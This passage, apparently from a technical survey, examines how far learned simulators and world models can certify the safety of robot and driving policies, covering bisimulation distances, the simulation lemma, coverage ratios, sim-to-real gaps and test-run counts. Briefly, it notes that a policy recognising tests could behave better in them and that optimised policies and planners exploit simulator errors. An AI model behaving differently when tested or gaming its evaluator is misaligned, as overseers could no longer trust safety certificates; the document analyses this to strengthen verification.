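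Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, apply bisimulation to agents that plan in skills, which are short sequences of low-level actions such as "turn right at the intersection". Two histories are equivalent if the same skills are available after both and each skill gives the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of reaching each equivalence class of histories. Longer skills need less detailed states because the skill itself handles details such as balance. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, abstract states carried 56 bits for 20-step skills and 121 bits for 5-step skills. The 20-step states recorded the robot's position more accurately but kept less information about its joint speeds.

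Skills could help with certification because a run of 1,000 steps contains only 50 skills of 20 steps each. For a total gap of 0.01 over the run, the loss could be 0.0002 per skill instead of 0.00001 per step. This helps only if the skills correct small disturbances, since otherwise the errors of the 20 steps add up within each skill.

The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove applies to a perfectly trained model. If the model is flexible enough to represent the data exactly and training reaches the global optimum, the encoder's classes form a temporally abstract bisimulation. The proof rests on the fact that the training objective equals

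−(entropy of the data) − (Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model).

At the optimum the divergence is 0, so the model's distribution is exactly that of the data.

Pinsker's inequality could extend this to an imperfect model if the divergence were known. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0002 would limit the error in the probability of any event in a recorded segment to 0.01. But the training objective is not enough to calculate the divergence, because the entropy of the data is unknown. A poor score may come from an inaccurate model or from an environment that is inherently hard to predict. The measured transition loss had the same problem with the fair coin.

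Skills also create a new risk, because the definition compares expected rewards during a skill and abstract states at its end, but not the safety labels in between. A robot could bump into someone at step 7 of a 20-step skill and still end in the right abstract state. Unless the reward penalises collisions, two histories can be equivalent even though only one leads to a collision.

### What is missing for video world models

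In the two papers by Delgrange and colleagues, each environment's state consists of two to eight numbers. A video world model predicts whole images, and it assigns the exact next image a probability close to 0. Suppose a model represents each frame by 256 symbols and assigns each correct symbol a probability of 0.99, given the earlier ones. The correct frame then has a probability of 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, so the measured loss is about 0.92. For a loss of 0.0001, the model would have to assign each correct symbol a probability of about 0.9999996.

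Most of this loss is unrelated to safety, since it includes every reflection and leaf. An encoder that kept only the positions and speeds of nearby objects would reduce the loss, but it would also have to keep everything else that affects future collisions, including information that a single image does not show. If it leaves something out, the transition loss increases, and in a random environment the estimator cannot distinguish that increase from harmless randomness.

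The theorem also does not apply to a robot policy that acts on raw images, because such a policy can respond differently to two images with the same latent state. Engineers would have to distil the policy first, then deploy the distilled copy and collect real runs with it. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

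## When the tested policy differs from the one that produced the data

The latent-model bounds of Delgrange and colleagues average the error over the states that one policy visits, so a new policy needs new runs. Engineers usually record data with an older policy or a human operator and then test a different policy in the simulator. The third premise is that the bound holds for the policy under test and for the conditions of use. It therefore requires either a bound that covers every policy in advance or a way to transfer a bound from one policy to another.

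### One policy or every policy

The distance d compares two Markov chains, and a Markov chain already has a policy built into it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, keep the actions and take the worst case over them. Their distance compares rewards and discounts the future. With labels instead of rewards, and without a discount, it becomes

d_all(s, t) = maxₐ min_ω Σ ω(u, v) · d_all(u, v)

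for states with equal labels, where ω is a coupling of the successors of s and t under action a. States with different labels are at distance 1, and d_all is again the least solution.

Suppose a machine cannot fail at normal speed but fails with probability 0.001 per step at double speed. Engineers record it only at normal speed, and their simulator never fails at either speed. For the policy that always chooses normal speed, the two chains are identical and d is 0. For all actions, the distance x between the working states satisfies

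x = max(x, 0.001 + 0.999 · x),

and the only solution is x = 1.

For any policy that chooses its actions from the labels it has seen, the probability that the labels of the two processes ever differ is at most d_all. As long as the labels match, the policy can take the same action in both processes, and the best coupling for that action keeps the expected distance from growing. This argument fails for a policy that reacts to something the labels omit.

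Ferns and colleagues prove that if the discount factor is γ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal values of two states differ by at most the discounted distance between them divided by 1 − γ. If the reward marks failure, the optimal policy is the one that fails most, so the distance bounds the error in the worst-case value that a model checker computes.

Because d_all covers every policy, one badly modelled action can raise it to 1 even if the tested policy never takes that action. *MICo* (2021) points out that the all-actions metric may be uninformative about behaviour under a given policy. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a single policy instead and shows that its distance bounds the difference in that policy's value. Engineers can also take the maximum over only some actions, for example leaving out double speed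 if an interlock physically prevents it.

### The simulation lemma

A simpler way to get a bound for all policies is to start from the one-step error and use the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve the lemma in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose the simulator and the real environment have the same states and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most ε for every state and action. For any fixed policy, let V(s) and V̂(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s in reality and in the simulator, and let g be the largest difference between V and V̂ over all states.

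1. The immediate rewards are equal, so the difference comes from the next state: V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · (ΣPV − ΣP̂V̂), where P and P̂ are the policy's transition probabilities.
2. This equals γ · ΣP(V − V̂) + γ · Σ(P − P̂)V̂. The first part is at most γg.
3. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and at most ε of the probability is in the wrong place, so the second part is at most γε/(1 − γ).

The same limits hold for V̂ − V. Hence g ≤ γg + γε/(1 − γ), which gives

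g ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

The calculation does not depend on the policy, because a policy can only mix actions and every action has an error of at most ε. For the same reason, the k-step bound holds for all policies if ε is valid for all of them.

The recursion is wasteful, as Lobel and Parr explain, because it lets a fresh ε of probability go wrong at every step, until more than all of it has. Using the factor (1 − ε)ᵗ from the k-step bound instead, they obtain

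g ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

No smaller bound is possible. The worst case is equivalent to comparing the machine without repairs to the simulator that never fails. The bound multiplied by 1 − γ equals the machine's discounted distance. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, the original lemma's bound is ten times the largest possible error, while the tight bound is 91% of it.

### When the error is known only on average

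A uniform ε requires data on every state and action, and recorded runs supply something weaker: an average error ε̄ over the states and actions that occur in the data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, transfer it to other policies through a coverage ratio. Call the ratio C. It is the smallest number for which the tested policy visits no combination of state and action more than C times as often as the data do. The average error along the tested policy's real runs is then at most C · ε̄, and by the coupling argument its label sequences in simulation and reality differ within k steps with probability at most

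k · C · ε̄.

In this example, the policy always runs the machine at double speed, the deadline is 100 steps, and the measured average error is 0.00001. Only steps taken while the machine is working matter, because a failed machine stays failed in both processes.

| Share of double speed in the data | Coverage ratio C | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
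| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 0% | infinite | none |

The bound has to cover the case where all of the error is at double speed. This case occurs if the simulator is perfect at normal speed and never fails at double speed. The true difference in the third row is then 0.095.

The ratios between two policies' action probabilities multiply along a run. If a robot reaches a loading dock only after five particular turns, and the recorded policy took each with probability 0.1, the dock appears in one recorded run in 100,000. A policy that always goes there has a ratio of 100,000 at the dock. Engineers can't calculate C from the action probabilities alone, because how often a new policy reaches each state also depends on the real environment. Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void when the data don't include the states that an adversarial policy would visit.

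*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the lemma that adds a term for the divergence between the two policies instead of multiplying by a ratio. In terms of labels, if the policies choose differently with probability at most β in every state, the bound is kε̄ + 2kβ. The factor of 2 appears because the policies can choose differently both in the real environment and in the simulator. The bound remains useful even where C is infinite, but only if the tested policy is nearly identical to the recorded one. With β = 0.001 and 100 steps, the second term is 0.2, and collecting more data from the recorded policy does not reduce it.

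### Policies drawn to the simulator's errors

Developers often train or select the tested policy in the same simulator used to test it, which makes the simulator's errors much more likely to matter than they would for an arbitrary policy. Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 policies, and each independently has a 1% chance of benefiting from an error that makes it look perfectly safe. A policy picked at random probably doesn't benefit from such an error, but at least one of the 1,000 does with probability 0.99996, so the policy with the lowest simulated failure rate is almost certainly a misjudged one.

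A 95% certificate for a policy fixed in advance therefore does not extend to the policy that wins such a comparison. The winning policy depends on the simulator, which depends on the data, so the policy is not independent of the errors in the data. A uniform bound on ε still applies because it holds for all policies at once.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that, in a finite Markov decision process, such a reversal exists in any set of policies that contains some policy and all small variations of it. The exceptions are when the model ranks all policies in the set exactly as reality does, or when all of them score equally in the model or in reality. The proof looks at small changes to a policy. Either every change that helps in the model also helps in reality, which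 forces the rankings to agree, or some change helps in one and hurts in the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent these reversals.

The reversal in the theorem may be small enough for a safety margin to absorb, so the theorem is less of a problem for certification than it sounds. The paper also bounds the size of reversals. With a one-step error of 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of policies has a reversal of more than 1 reward unit in both directions as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most 101 steps. Over 101 steps, 1 unit is about 1% of the largest possible total.

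Optimizing a plan for longer in a learned simulator can make it much less likely to work outside that simulator. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that search a released world model for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal. In one navigation task with 148 problems, the planner sampled 300 action sequences per round and shifted its sampling towards the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After 11 rounds, 56% of its plans worked when executed in a conventional simulator. This dropped to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

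The paper's attempts to catch the bad plans show how well some simple coverage checks work. Restricting each action to the range of the training data reduced the loss from 52% to 37% in the navigation task, but left it at 16% in a robot-arm task, where the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's predicted cost separated working plans from failing ones barely better than chance. Adding a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states, and penalising plans whose actions do not match, raised success in the navigation task from 39% to 76%, but the planner still failed on about a quarter of the problems, which is far from certification.

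In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game entirely inside a learned simulator. When the simulator predicted that a tower would fall in games like its training data, it was right 71% of the time. In the policy's own games, it was right only 29% of the time and predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred. The policy's real win rate repeatedly collapsed during training, and no quantity measured inside the simulator tracked the collapses. Kieto then retrained the simulator continuously on the policy's latest real games and kept the policy close to the version that had won most in real play. The policy's win rate when playing from one side of the map rose from 34% to 70%. This method needed about 46,000 real games, which is practical for a computer game but would be unacceptable if the data had to come from real crashes.

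Dann and colleagues search for the errors deliberately. They train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's estimated one-step error, use it to collect data in the real environment, and retrain the simulator on that data. Policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best achievable reward in all four control tasks. Policies trained in simulators built from data collected by an ordinary reward-seeking policy failed in three of the four. The "real" environment in these experiments was also a physics simulator. The method has two weaknesses for certification. The error-seeking policy has to visit dangerous states, and the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst error.

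Policies do not always exploit a learned model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a swing-up task, and attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Replanning starts each prediction from a new real observation, before errors accumulate. A long test inside the simulator has no real observations to correct it, so errors can build up.

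The bias is milder for policies that were not optimised in the simulator. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two earlier world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line fitted to a baseline model's scores gives a simulated success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success across six robot policies, but its model replayed the actions each policy had taken in reality, so errors in the simulated images could not affect the policies' actions.

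### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Searching a simulator for failures has the opposite bias. If 0.1% of test scenarios cause real failures and another 1% fail only because of simulator faults, a search that finds every failure returns ten false ones for each real one.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures found in one simulator also occur in others, using three lane-keeping systems and three conventional driving simulators. When they searched with a single simulator, on average 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. When they searched for scenarios that fail in several simulators at once, the figure was 70%. Simulators can share a fault, so agreement between them is only a proxy for a road test.

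*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes false alarms, where a failure in the simulator doesn't happen in reality, from false confidence, where the simulator misses a failure that does. Engineers can handle false alarms by rechecking, as in *SimFusion* (2026), which reruns every failure found in a crude simulator in a more detailed one. But they can't recheck a failure that the search never reported, so these methods improve the list of known faults without supporting a claim that it is complete.

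### The smallest simulator for any agent

An engineer who does not know which agent will be tested could ask for a simulator that no agent can tell from the original. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem in *AI in a vat*. They start with a detailed world model and ask how small it can become without any agent noticing.

Rosas and colleagues focus on a world model's interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. An outcome includes everything the agent observes. No agent, however capable, can distinguish two world models with the same interface. They shrink a model by merging bisimilar hidden states, meaning states that behave alike under every action.

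Their definition is too weak because it compares the probabilities of the outcome and of the next class separately. Suppose one state emits either 0 followed by endless 0s or 1 followed by endless 1s, with equal probability. Another emits either 0 followed by endless 1s or 1 followed by endless 0s, also with equal probability. The separate probabilities are the same for both states, but an agent can tell the states apart after two observations. The definition needs to compare the joint probabilities of the outcome and the next class, as the paper's definition of a reduction does.

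With that correction, merging preserves the interface exactly, but the result may not be the smallest model. For example, suppose a cracked part always fails, a sound part never does, and a third part fails with probability 1/2. No two are bisimilar, but if no action reveals a crack, the third is redundant because the simulator can replace it at random with a cracked or a sound part. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary model. Allowing negative "probabilities" can shrink the model further, but nobody can sample runs from such a model, so it cannot serve as a test environment.

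Some models of an environment have states that can be computed from past actions and outcomes. Merging bisimilar states in any of these models gives the same smallest model, the ε-transducer, which groups histories that lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. The ε in its name does not denote an error.

These results assume exact merging and are relative to the original world model. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate merging to future work and note that merging by a bisimulation metric would distort the interface. An approximate version would need to limit that distortion for every agent, and the k-step bound suggests how. If matched states differ by at most ε in the joint probabilities of the outcome and the next state, for every action, then any agent's whole experience differs within k steps with probability at most kε. The original model's error relative to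 reality adds to this difference.

### What the labels leave out

The interface contains everything the agent sees, but the labels in a safety test may record only "working" and "failed". Suppose the simulator of the earlier machine, which fails only at double speed, has exactly the right failure probabilities at both speeds. With these two labels, d_all is 0. But the simulated camera images are slightly blurred, and the policy runs the machine at normal speed when the image is blurred and at double speed otherwise. The machine therefore never fails in the simulator, but in reality it fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63.

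This does not require intent, since a network may have learned to be cautious when edges are soft. A policy that recognises tests and behaves better in them would produce the same numbers. A model that omits the static on a background television is a perfect simulator only for policies that ignore the static, although Dann and colleagues describe it as perfect for all policies.

Adding the image to the labels solves the problem in principle. If the labels include everything the policy observes, the guarantee from a small distance holds for every policy, including one that looks for signs of a test. With equal numbers of real and simulated runs, no detector can distinguish them with accuracy above 1/2 + η/2, where η is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated observation sequences. For η = 0.01, that limit is 50.5%.

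However, η will usually be large. Engineers can train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated recordings of the same policy, and if it is right 90% of the time, η is at least 0.8. The certificate then guarantees very little, even if the tested policy ignores every difference the classifier found. A classifier that does no better than chance does not prove that η is small, since a better one may exist. The observations also include more than images. *ProWorld* (2026) argues that a simulator for robot tests has to supply every camera view and internal measurements such as joint positions.

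A compromise is to label only the features that the policy uses, such as the positions and speeds of nearby objects. This requires a guarantee that the policy uses nothing else. Giving the policy only those features as input guarantees this, but the program that extracts them from real images then needs its own test. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test driving systems, likewise judged that a simulator good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, where lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour matter.

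The bisimulation distance already accounts for the effect of hidden state, such as bearing wear, on later failures, so hidden state does not need a separate label. But engineers who cannot observe the wear cannot estimate that effect for a policy that causes more wear than the one that produced the data.

### Changes after the data were collected

Even a perfect bound on the simulator's distance from the real environment applies only to the environment as it was when the data were collected. By the triangle inequality, the simulator's distance from today's environment is at most its distance from the earlier environment plus the distance between the two environments. The old data can bound the simulator's distance from the earlier environment but contain no information about how much the environment has changed since.

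Suppose wear raises the machine's failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 per step. This increase of 0.0002 raises the probability of failure within 1,000 steps from 0.095 to 0.259. A certificate with η = 0.003 would be wrong by a factor of more than fifty, even if it was correct when issued.

Engineers can assume a limit on how fast the environment changes. If the one-step error grows by at most v per day, the k-step bound after t days is k(ε + vt), and the certificate expires when this exceeds the margin. With k = 1,000 and 0.005 of the margin left after subtracting kε, a v of 0.0000001 allows 50 days. Justifying v is difficult. Slow wear may have a known maximum rate, but a software update or a new type of vehicle on the road can change the environment overnight. New runs can reveal a change only after it has happened, and detecting a small rise in the rate of a rare failure takes about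 as much data as measuring the original rate did.

Deploying a policy can change how people behave. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the economist Robert Lucas's warning that policies derived from an estimated model can fail because people adapt to them. For example, pedestrians may step out more readily once they learn that automated cars always brake, and data recorded before deployment cannot show this.

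Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* described compressing networks to fit a vehicle's hardware and then testing them in simulation again. The compressed network is a new policy, and a certificate for the original covers it only if the bound holds for all policies or if someone has bounded how often the two networks choose different actions.

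## Guarantees for a single safety property from simulated and real tests

A bisimulation distance bounds the error for every event defined on the labels, including many unrelated to safety. Engineers who need only one failure probability can try to bound it directly, most simply by testing the real system.

### The cost of real tests

By the 3/n limit, about 30,000 independent real runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per run is below 0.0001. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs. The runs must represent the conditions of use, and the result holds only for the policy that produced them.

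Bounding the rate of road deaths requires much more testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND figure that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over twelve years to cover that distance.

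*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how much failure-free operation would restore an assessor's 95% confidence after one failure, using four conservative ways of updating on the evidence. All four give the same bound as long as nothing fails, but under one of them, no finite amount of failure-free operation would restore that confidence after a failure.

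### Why a simulator does not reduce this cost by itself

Engineers can run each test scenario both in the simulator and in reality. The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability of a missed failure, meaning a scenario that fails in reality but not in the simulator. To certify a limit of 0.0001, they have to show that missed failures are rarer than that, which takes about 30,000 paired runs without a missed failure. Each pair includes a real run, so if none of the real runs fails, those runs alone are enough to certify the same limit.

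Other ways of using the simulator have the same problem. One real environment might never fail, while a second is identical except for a hidden fault that makes each run fail with probability 0.0001, independently of everything the engineers can observe beforehand. With probability 0.9999ⁿ, n real runs in the second environment contain no failure, and the data then look exactly like data from the first. Simulated runs don't help distinguish the two environments, because the simulator is the same in both cases.

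A method that always certifies the first environment as having a failure probability below 0.0001 will therefore also certify the second with probability at least 0.9999ⁿ. Certifying the second is an error, so 95% confidence requires 0.9999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000. A method that certifies the first environment only half the time still needs about 23,000 real runs. The limit also applies to bisimulation distances, since a distance below 0.0001 from a simulator that never fails would certify a failure probability below 0.0001.

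Engineers can use fewer real runs only if they make an assumption that rules out the hidden fault. Suppose a vehicle can crash only in fog, and fog occurs on one trip in 1,000. To show that the crash probability per trip is below 0.0001, engineers then need to show only that the crash probability in fog is below 0.1, and 29 trips in staged fog without a crash are enough. If the vehicle can also crash in clear weather, they need about 30,000 trips again.

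Independence between failures can reduce the number of tests needed by nearly as much. Suppose a vehicle crashes only when both of its brakes fail on the same trip. If the brakes fail independently, showing that each fails with probability below 0.01 is enough to show that the crash probability is below 0.0001. About 370 trips without a failure of either brake show this at 95% confidence. But if ice disables both brakes on one trip in 5,000, the true crash probability is 0.0002, and the 370 trips have only a 7% chance of including such a trip.

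### The worst environment consistent with the data

An interval Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a range, such as 0 to 0.0003. A robust Markov decision process allows other sets of distributions, for example all those within a given total variation distance of the observed frequencies. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to compute the worst case over such sets step by step.

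For a fixed policy, let W₀(s) be 1 if s is a failed state and 0 otherwise. Failed states keep the value 1, and for every other state

Wⱼ₊₁(s) = max Σ p(s′) · Wⱼ(s′),

where the maximum is over all distributions p allowed in state s. Wₖ(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps in every environment that respects the ranges. If all the ranges are correct together with confidence 1−α, the bound has the same confidence.

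The maximum is easy to find when the probabilities are given as ranges. Each successor first gets its smallest allowed probability. The remainder then goes to the most dangerous successor, up to its largest allowed probability, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. In the table, the smallest probabilities add up to 0.988, so 0.012 remains to distribute.

| Next state | Allowed probability | Worst failure probability from there | Probability in the worst case |
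|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 to 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Warning | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Working | 0.98 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.9877 |

The worst failure probability from the current state is 0.0003 · 1 + 0.012 · 0.05 + 0.9877 · 0.001, or about 0.0019.

This calculation weights each error by its effect on failure. If rain does not affect failures, rainy and dry states have the same value W, and uncertainty about the weather adds nothing to the bound. The one-step error ε would include all of that uncertainty. The method also works for the earlier coin example. If the data put the probability of tails between 0.499 and 0.501, the long-run frequency of tails lies in the same range, even though the undiscounted distance from a fair coin can be as large as 1.

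The bound may be too cautious, because it uses the worst-case probabilities for each state separately. A worn bearing might raise the failure probability at high speed or at low speed but never at both, and the bound would still include both increases. More seriously, the method needs a list of states and enough visits to each of them. The probability of a failure that never occurred still has a range of 0 to about 3/n, so the engineers save real runs only if they know something about the environment's structure, such as that crashes occur only in fog.

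### Reusing data for new policies

Direct tests must be repeated for every new policy, while a bound on the one-step error can cover all policies. For runs of 1,000 steps and a limit of 0.0001 per run, the one-step error ε has to be about 0.0000001. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, ruling out an unseen failure at this level takes about 99 million visits to each combination, or 99 million runs in total. Directly testing 3,300 policies would take the same number of runs, so few developers would save runs by using the bound.

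Small software updates offer a cheaper kind of reuse. Engineers can feed the recorded observations from old runs to the new policy and check whether it would have chosen the same actions. Until the first difference, the old run is also a valid run of the new policy. Hence

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + r · f,

where r is the share of runs in which the policies ever differ and f is the new policy's failure probability after the first difference. If the old failure probability is below 0.00005 and r is 1%, it is enough to show that f is below 0.005. That takes about 600 clean tests that start from such differences, provided the engineers can recreate those situations faithfully.

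### Measuring the gap between simulated and real behaviour

Another approach measures how far the real system departs from the model's predictions and then tests the policy with disturbances of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, put robots in random states, gave them random commands, and compared each robot's next state with the prediction of a simple motion model. They used the largest of N measured differences as the gap. The gap is too small for more than a share q of new cases only if all N samples happened to avoid that share. The confidence that it covers at least 1−q of cases is therefore

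1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Akella and colleagues took 600 measurements with small robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium and calculated a gap between simulation and reality that covers 99.5% of cases at 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave a gap that covers 97% of cases at the same confidence. The team then chose controllers that succeeded in simulation with random disturbances up to the size of the gap. In follow-up tests on the real robots, all 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 runs of the four-legged robot succeeded.

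These results are encouraging, but 40 clean runs show only that the failure probability is below about 7%, and ten show that it is below 26%. The gap does not provide a stronger guarantee for a whole run. If each of 200 steps can exceed the gap with probability 0.005, these probabilities sum to 1, so the bound is vacuous. Covering all 200 steps with probability 0.99 would take about 60,000 measurements. They would also have to come from the states and commands that occur when the controller is in use, not from random ones.

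The simulated disturbances were also random, whereas real model errors often have a consistent direction. If the controller doesn't correct them, 200 errors of size 1 in the same direction move a robot by 200, while 200 errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 typically move it by about 8.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap depend on the state and the command. In an earlier version of their method, they assumed a deterministic simulator. When they ran a controller designed with that version 1,000 times in a simulator with random disturbances, the robot collided 44 times. A controller designed with the new gap had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

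The guarantee covers only the average trajectory. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average trajectory goes safely down the middle. The stated confidence of about 96% is also doubtful, because the proof bounds the sampling error for only one state and command at a time. A guarantee for all of them at once requires adding up the error probabilities. For one component of the state, the stated error probability is 0.0028, so the sum over the robot's 441 possible commands is already above 1. The paper compared a mathematical model with a conventional simulator, so the gap to real hardware remains to be measured.

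**Whole trajectories.** *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) compares whole trajectories, which avoids adding up errors over steps. Two systems conform if, given the same input, their trajectories stay within a distance r of each other except with probability β. The failure probabilities add, as in the earlier coupling bound with a tolerance. If the simulated system stays at least c away from a collision except with probability β′, the real system stays at least c − r away except with probability β + β′.

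Qin and colleagues find r with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution of the distances. They sort the distances from n paired runs and set r to the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. This rank exists only if n is at least 1/β − 1, so β = 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 pairs.

That is fewer than 30,000 because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the data sets the engineers might have collected. With 9,999 pairs, r is the largest distance in the data, and the true probability of exceeding it is above 0.0001 for 37% of such data sets. For 95% confidence, the engineers still need about 30,000 pairs.

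The bound can also be too loose to use. In one of their examples, with β and β′ both 0.05, the first system had a margin of 0.30, but r was 0.71. The guaranteed margin for the second system was therefore −0.41, although its actual margin was 0.11. In a lane-keeping example, r was 1.88 and the allowed deviation from the lane centre was 2.25. The first controller would have to stay within 0.37 of the centre for the safety result to transfer to the second. Both examples compare two controllers rather than a simulator with reality, but the calculation is the same.

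Qin and colleagues point out that two systems with identical probabilities can fail to conform when compared through paired runs, because independent random events push their trajectories apart. The bisimulation distance avoids this by using the best coupling, but engineers cannot impose that coupling on real tests, for example by making real wind repeat the gusts from a simulation.

For a single safety property, the trajectories don't have to match. In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020) test whether two systems satisfy chosen requirements with nearly the same probability. In one application, they compare the startup times of a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain. Qin and colleagues object that systems can pass such a test while behaving completely differently. That matters only if engineers later want to check a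 property they haven't tested.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even an inaccurate simulator can reduce the number of real tests if its results correlate with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use n scenarios with both a real result F and a simulated result G, plus k scenarios with only a simulated result. Their estimate of the average real result is

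average of F − b · (average of G in the pairs − average of G in the extra runs).

If the simulated results in the pairs are higher than usual, the paired scenarios were probably unusual, and the formula corrects the real average accordingly. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount does no harm, because its error cancels. With the best choice of b, the variance of the estimate is

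(1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between F and G from run to run. Luo and colleagues tested this on real driving data from NVIDIA and on a four-legged robot.

| Test | Paired runs | Extra simulated runs | Correlation | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance to another vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 82.9% |
| Nearest distance to another vehicle, curves | 75 | 423 | above 0.9 | 69.5% |
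| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 138 | 781 | above 0.9 | 81.7% |
| Robot's error in following a commanded speed | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

In the first row, the 138 pairs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs alone. In the last row, the simulator barely helped. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6% overall.

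These figures are for averages of quantities that vary in every run. For a rare failure, F and G are 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If the simulator has the correct failure rate and reproduces a share s of the real failures, ρ is close to s. With s = 0.9 and unlimited simulated runs, the engineers need about a fifth as many real runs. But without a simulator, estimating a failure probability of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% of that probability takes about a million real runs, so even with the simulator they would need about 190,000.

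The method is unsafe when the data contain no failures. For the simulator that never fails, G is always 0. If the real runs also have no failures, the estimated failure probability and its estimated variance are both 0. The usual confidence interval then contains only 0, even after only ten runs. An interval that is valid for rare events would still extend to about 3/n. Luo and colleagues list rare, extreme outcomes as a subject for future work, and they assume that both real and simulated scenarios come from the conditions of use.

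### When the dynamics are known

Control engineers often know the equations of a system and want to replace it with a simpler model. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate introduced an approximate simulation relation for this purpose in 2017. It pairs states of the detailed system with states of the simple model so that their outputs differ by at most r. Every action in the simple model must have a matching action in the detailed system that keeps the next states paired with probability at least 1 − δ. The detailed system's probability of failure within k steps is then at most the simple model's probability of coming within r of failure, plus kδ.

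This is ε-bisimulation with a tolerance for small differences in position, and the tolerance can make a large difference. Suppose a car's distance from the lane centre, in centimetres, follows

x′ = 0.9x + w,

where w is a random gust with a standard deviation of 1. The simple model rounds the position to a whole centimetre after each step. If both models receive the same gusts, the difference between them shrinks to 0.9 times its size in each step and then grows by at most 0.5. It therefore never exceeds 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 centimetres. The bound holds for any number of steps, with δ = 0.

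The equations can be approximate. Suppose the true factor is between 0.89 and 0.91, and failure means drifting more than 50 centimetres from the centre. Until the car fails, the error in the factor adds at most another 0.5 centimetres per step to the difference between the real car and the simple model, so that difference stays below 10 centimetres. The real car can fail only if the simple model has drifted at least 40 centimetres. No amount of data could give such a guarantee without an assumption about the equations.

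The engineer can also choose whether to count an error towards r or δ. A crosswind that adds 0.1 centimetres per step raises r by only 1 centimetre. If it counts towards δ instead, δ is 0.04, the total variation distance between the two gust distributions, and kδ reaches 1 after 25 steps.

The example works for unlimited time because the car's steering keeps reducing old errors. Tkachev and Abate do not assume this kind of stability, so most of their results cover a fixed number of steps. In his 2019 thesis, *Bisimilar stochastic systems*, Tkachev likewise reports that the error guarantees work mostly for finite horizons, and he develops separate methods for other properties. Neither approach applies directly to a video model, which has no simple equations that engineers could compare with the real ones.

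### Simulators written as code

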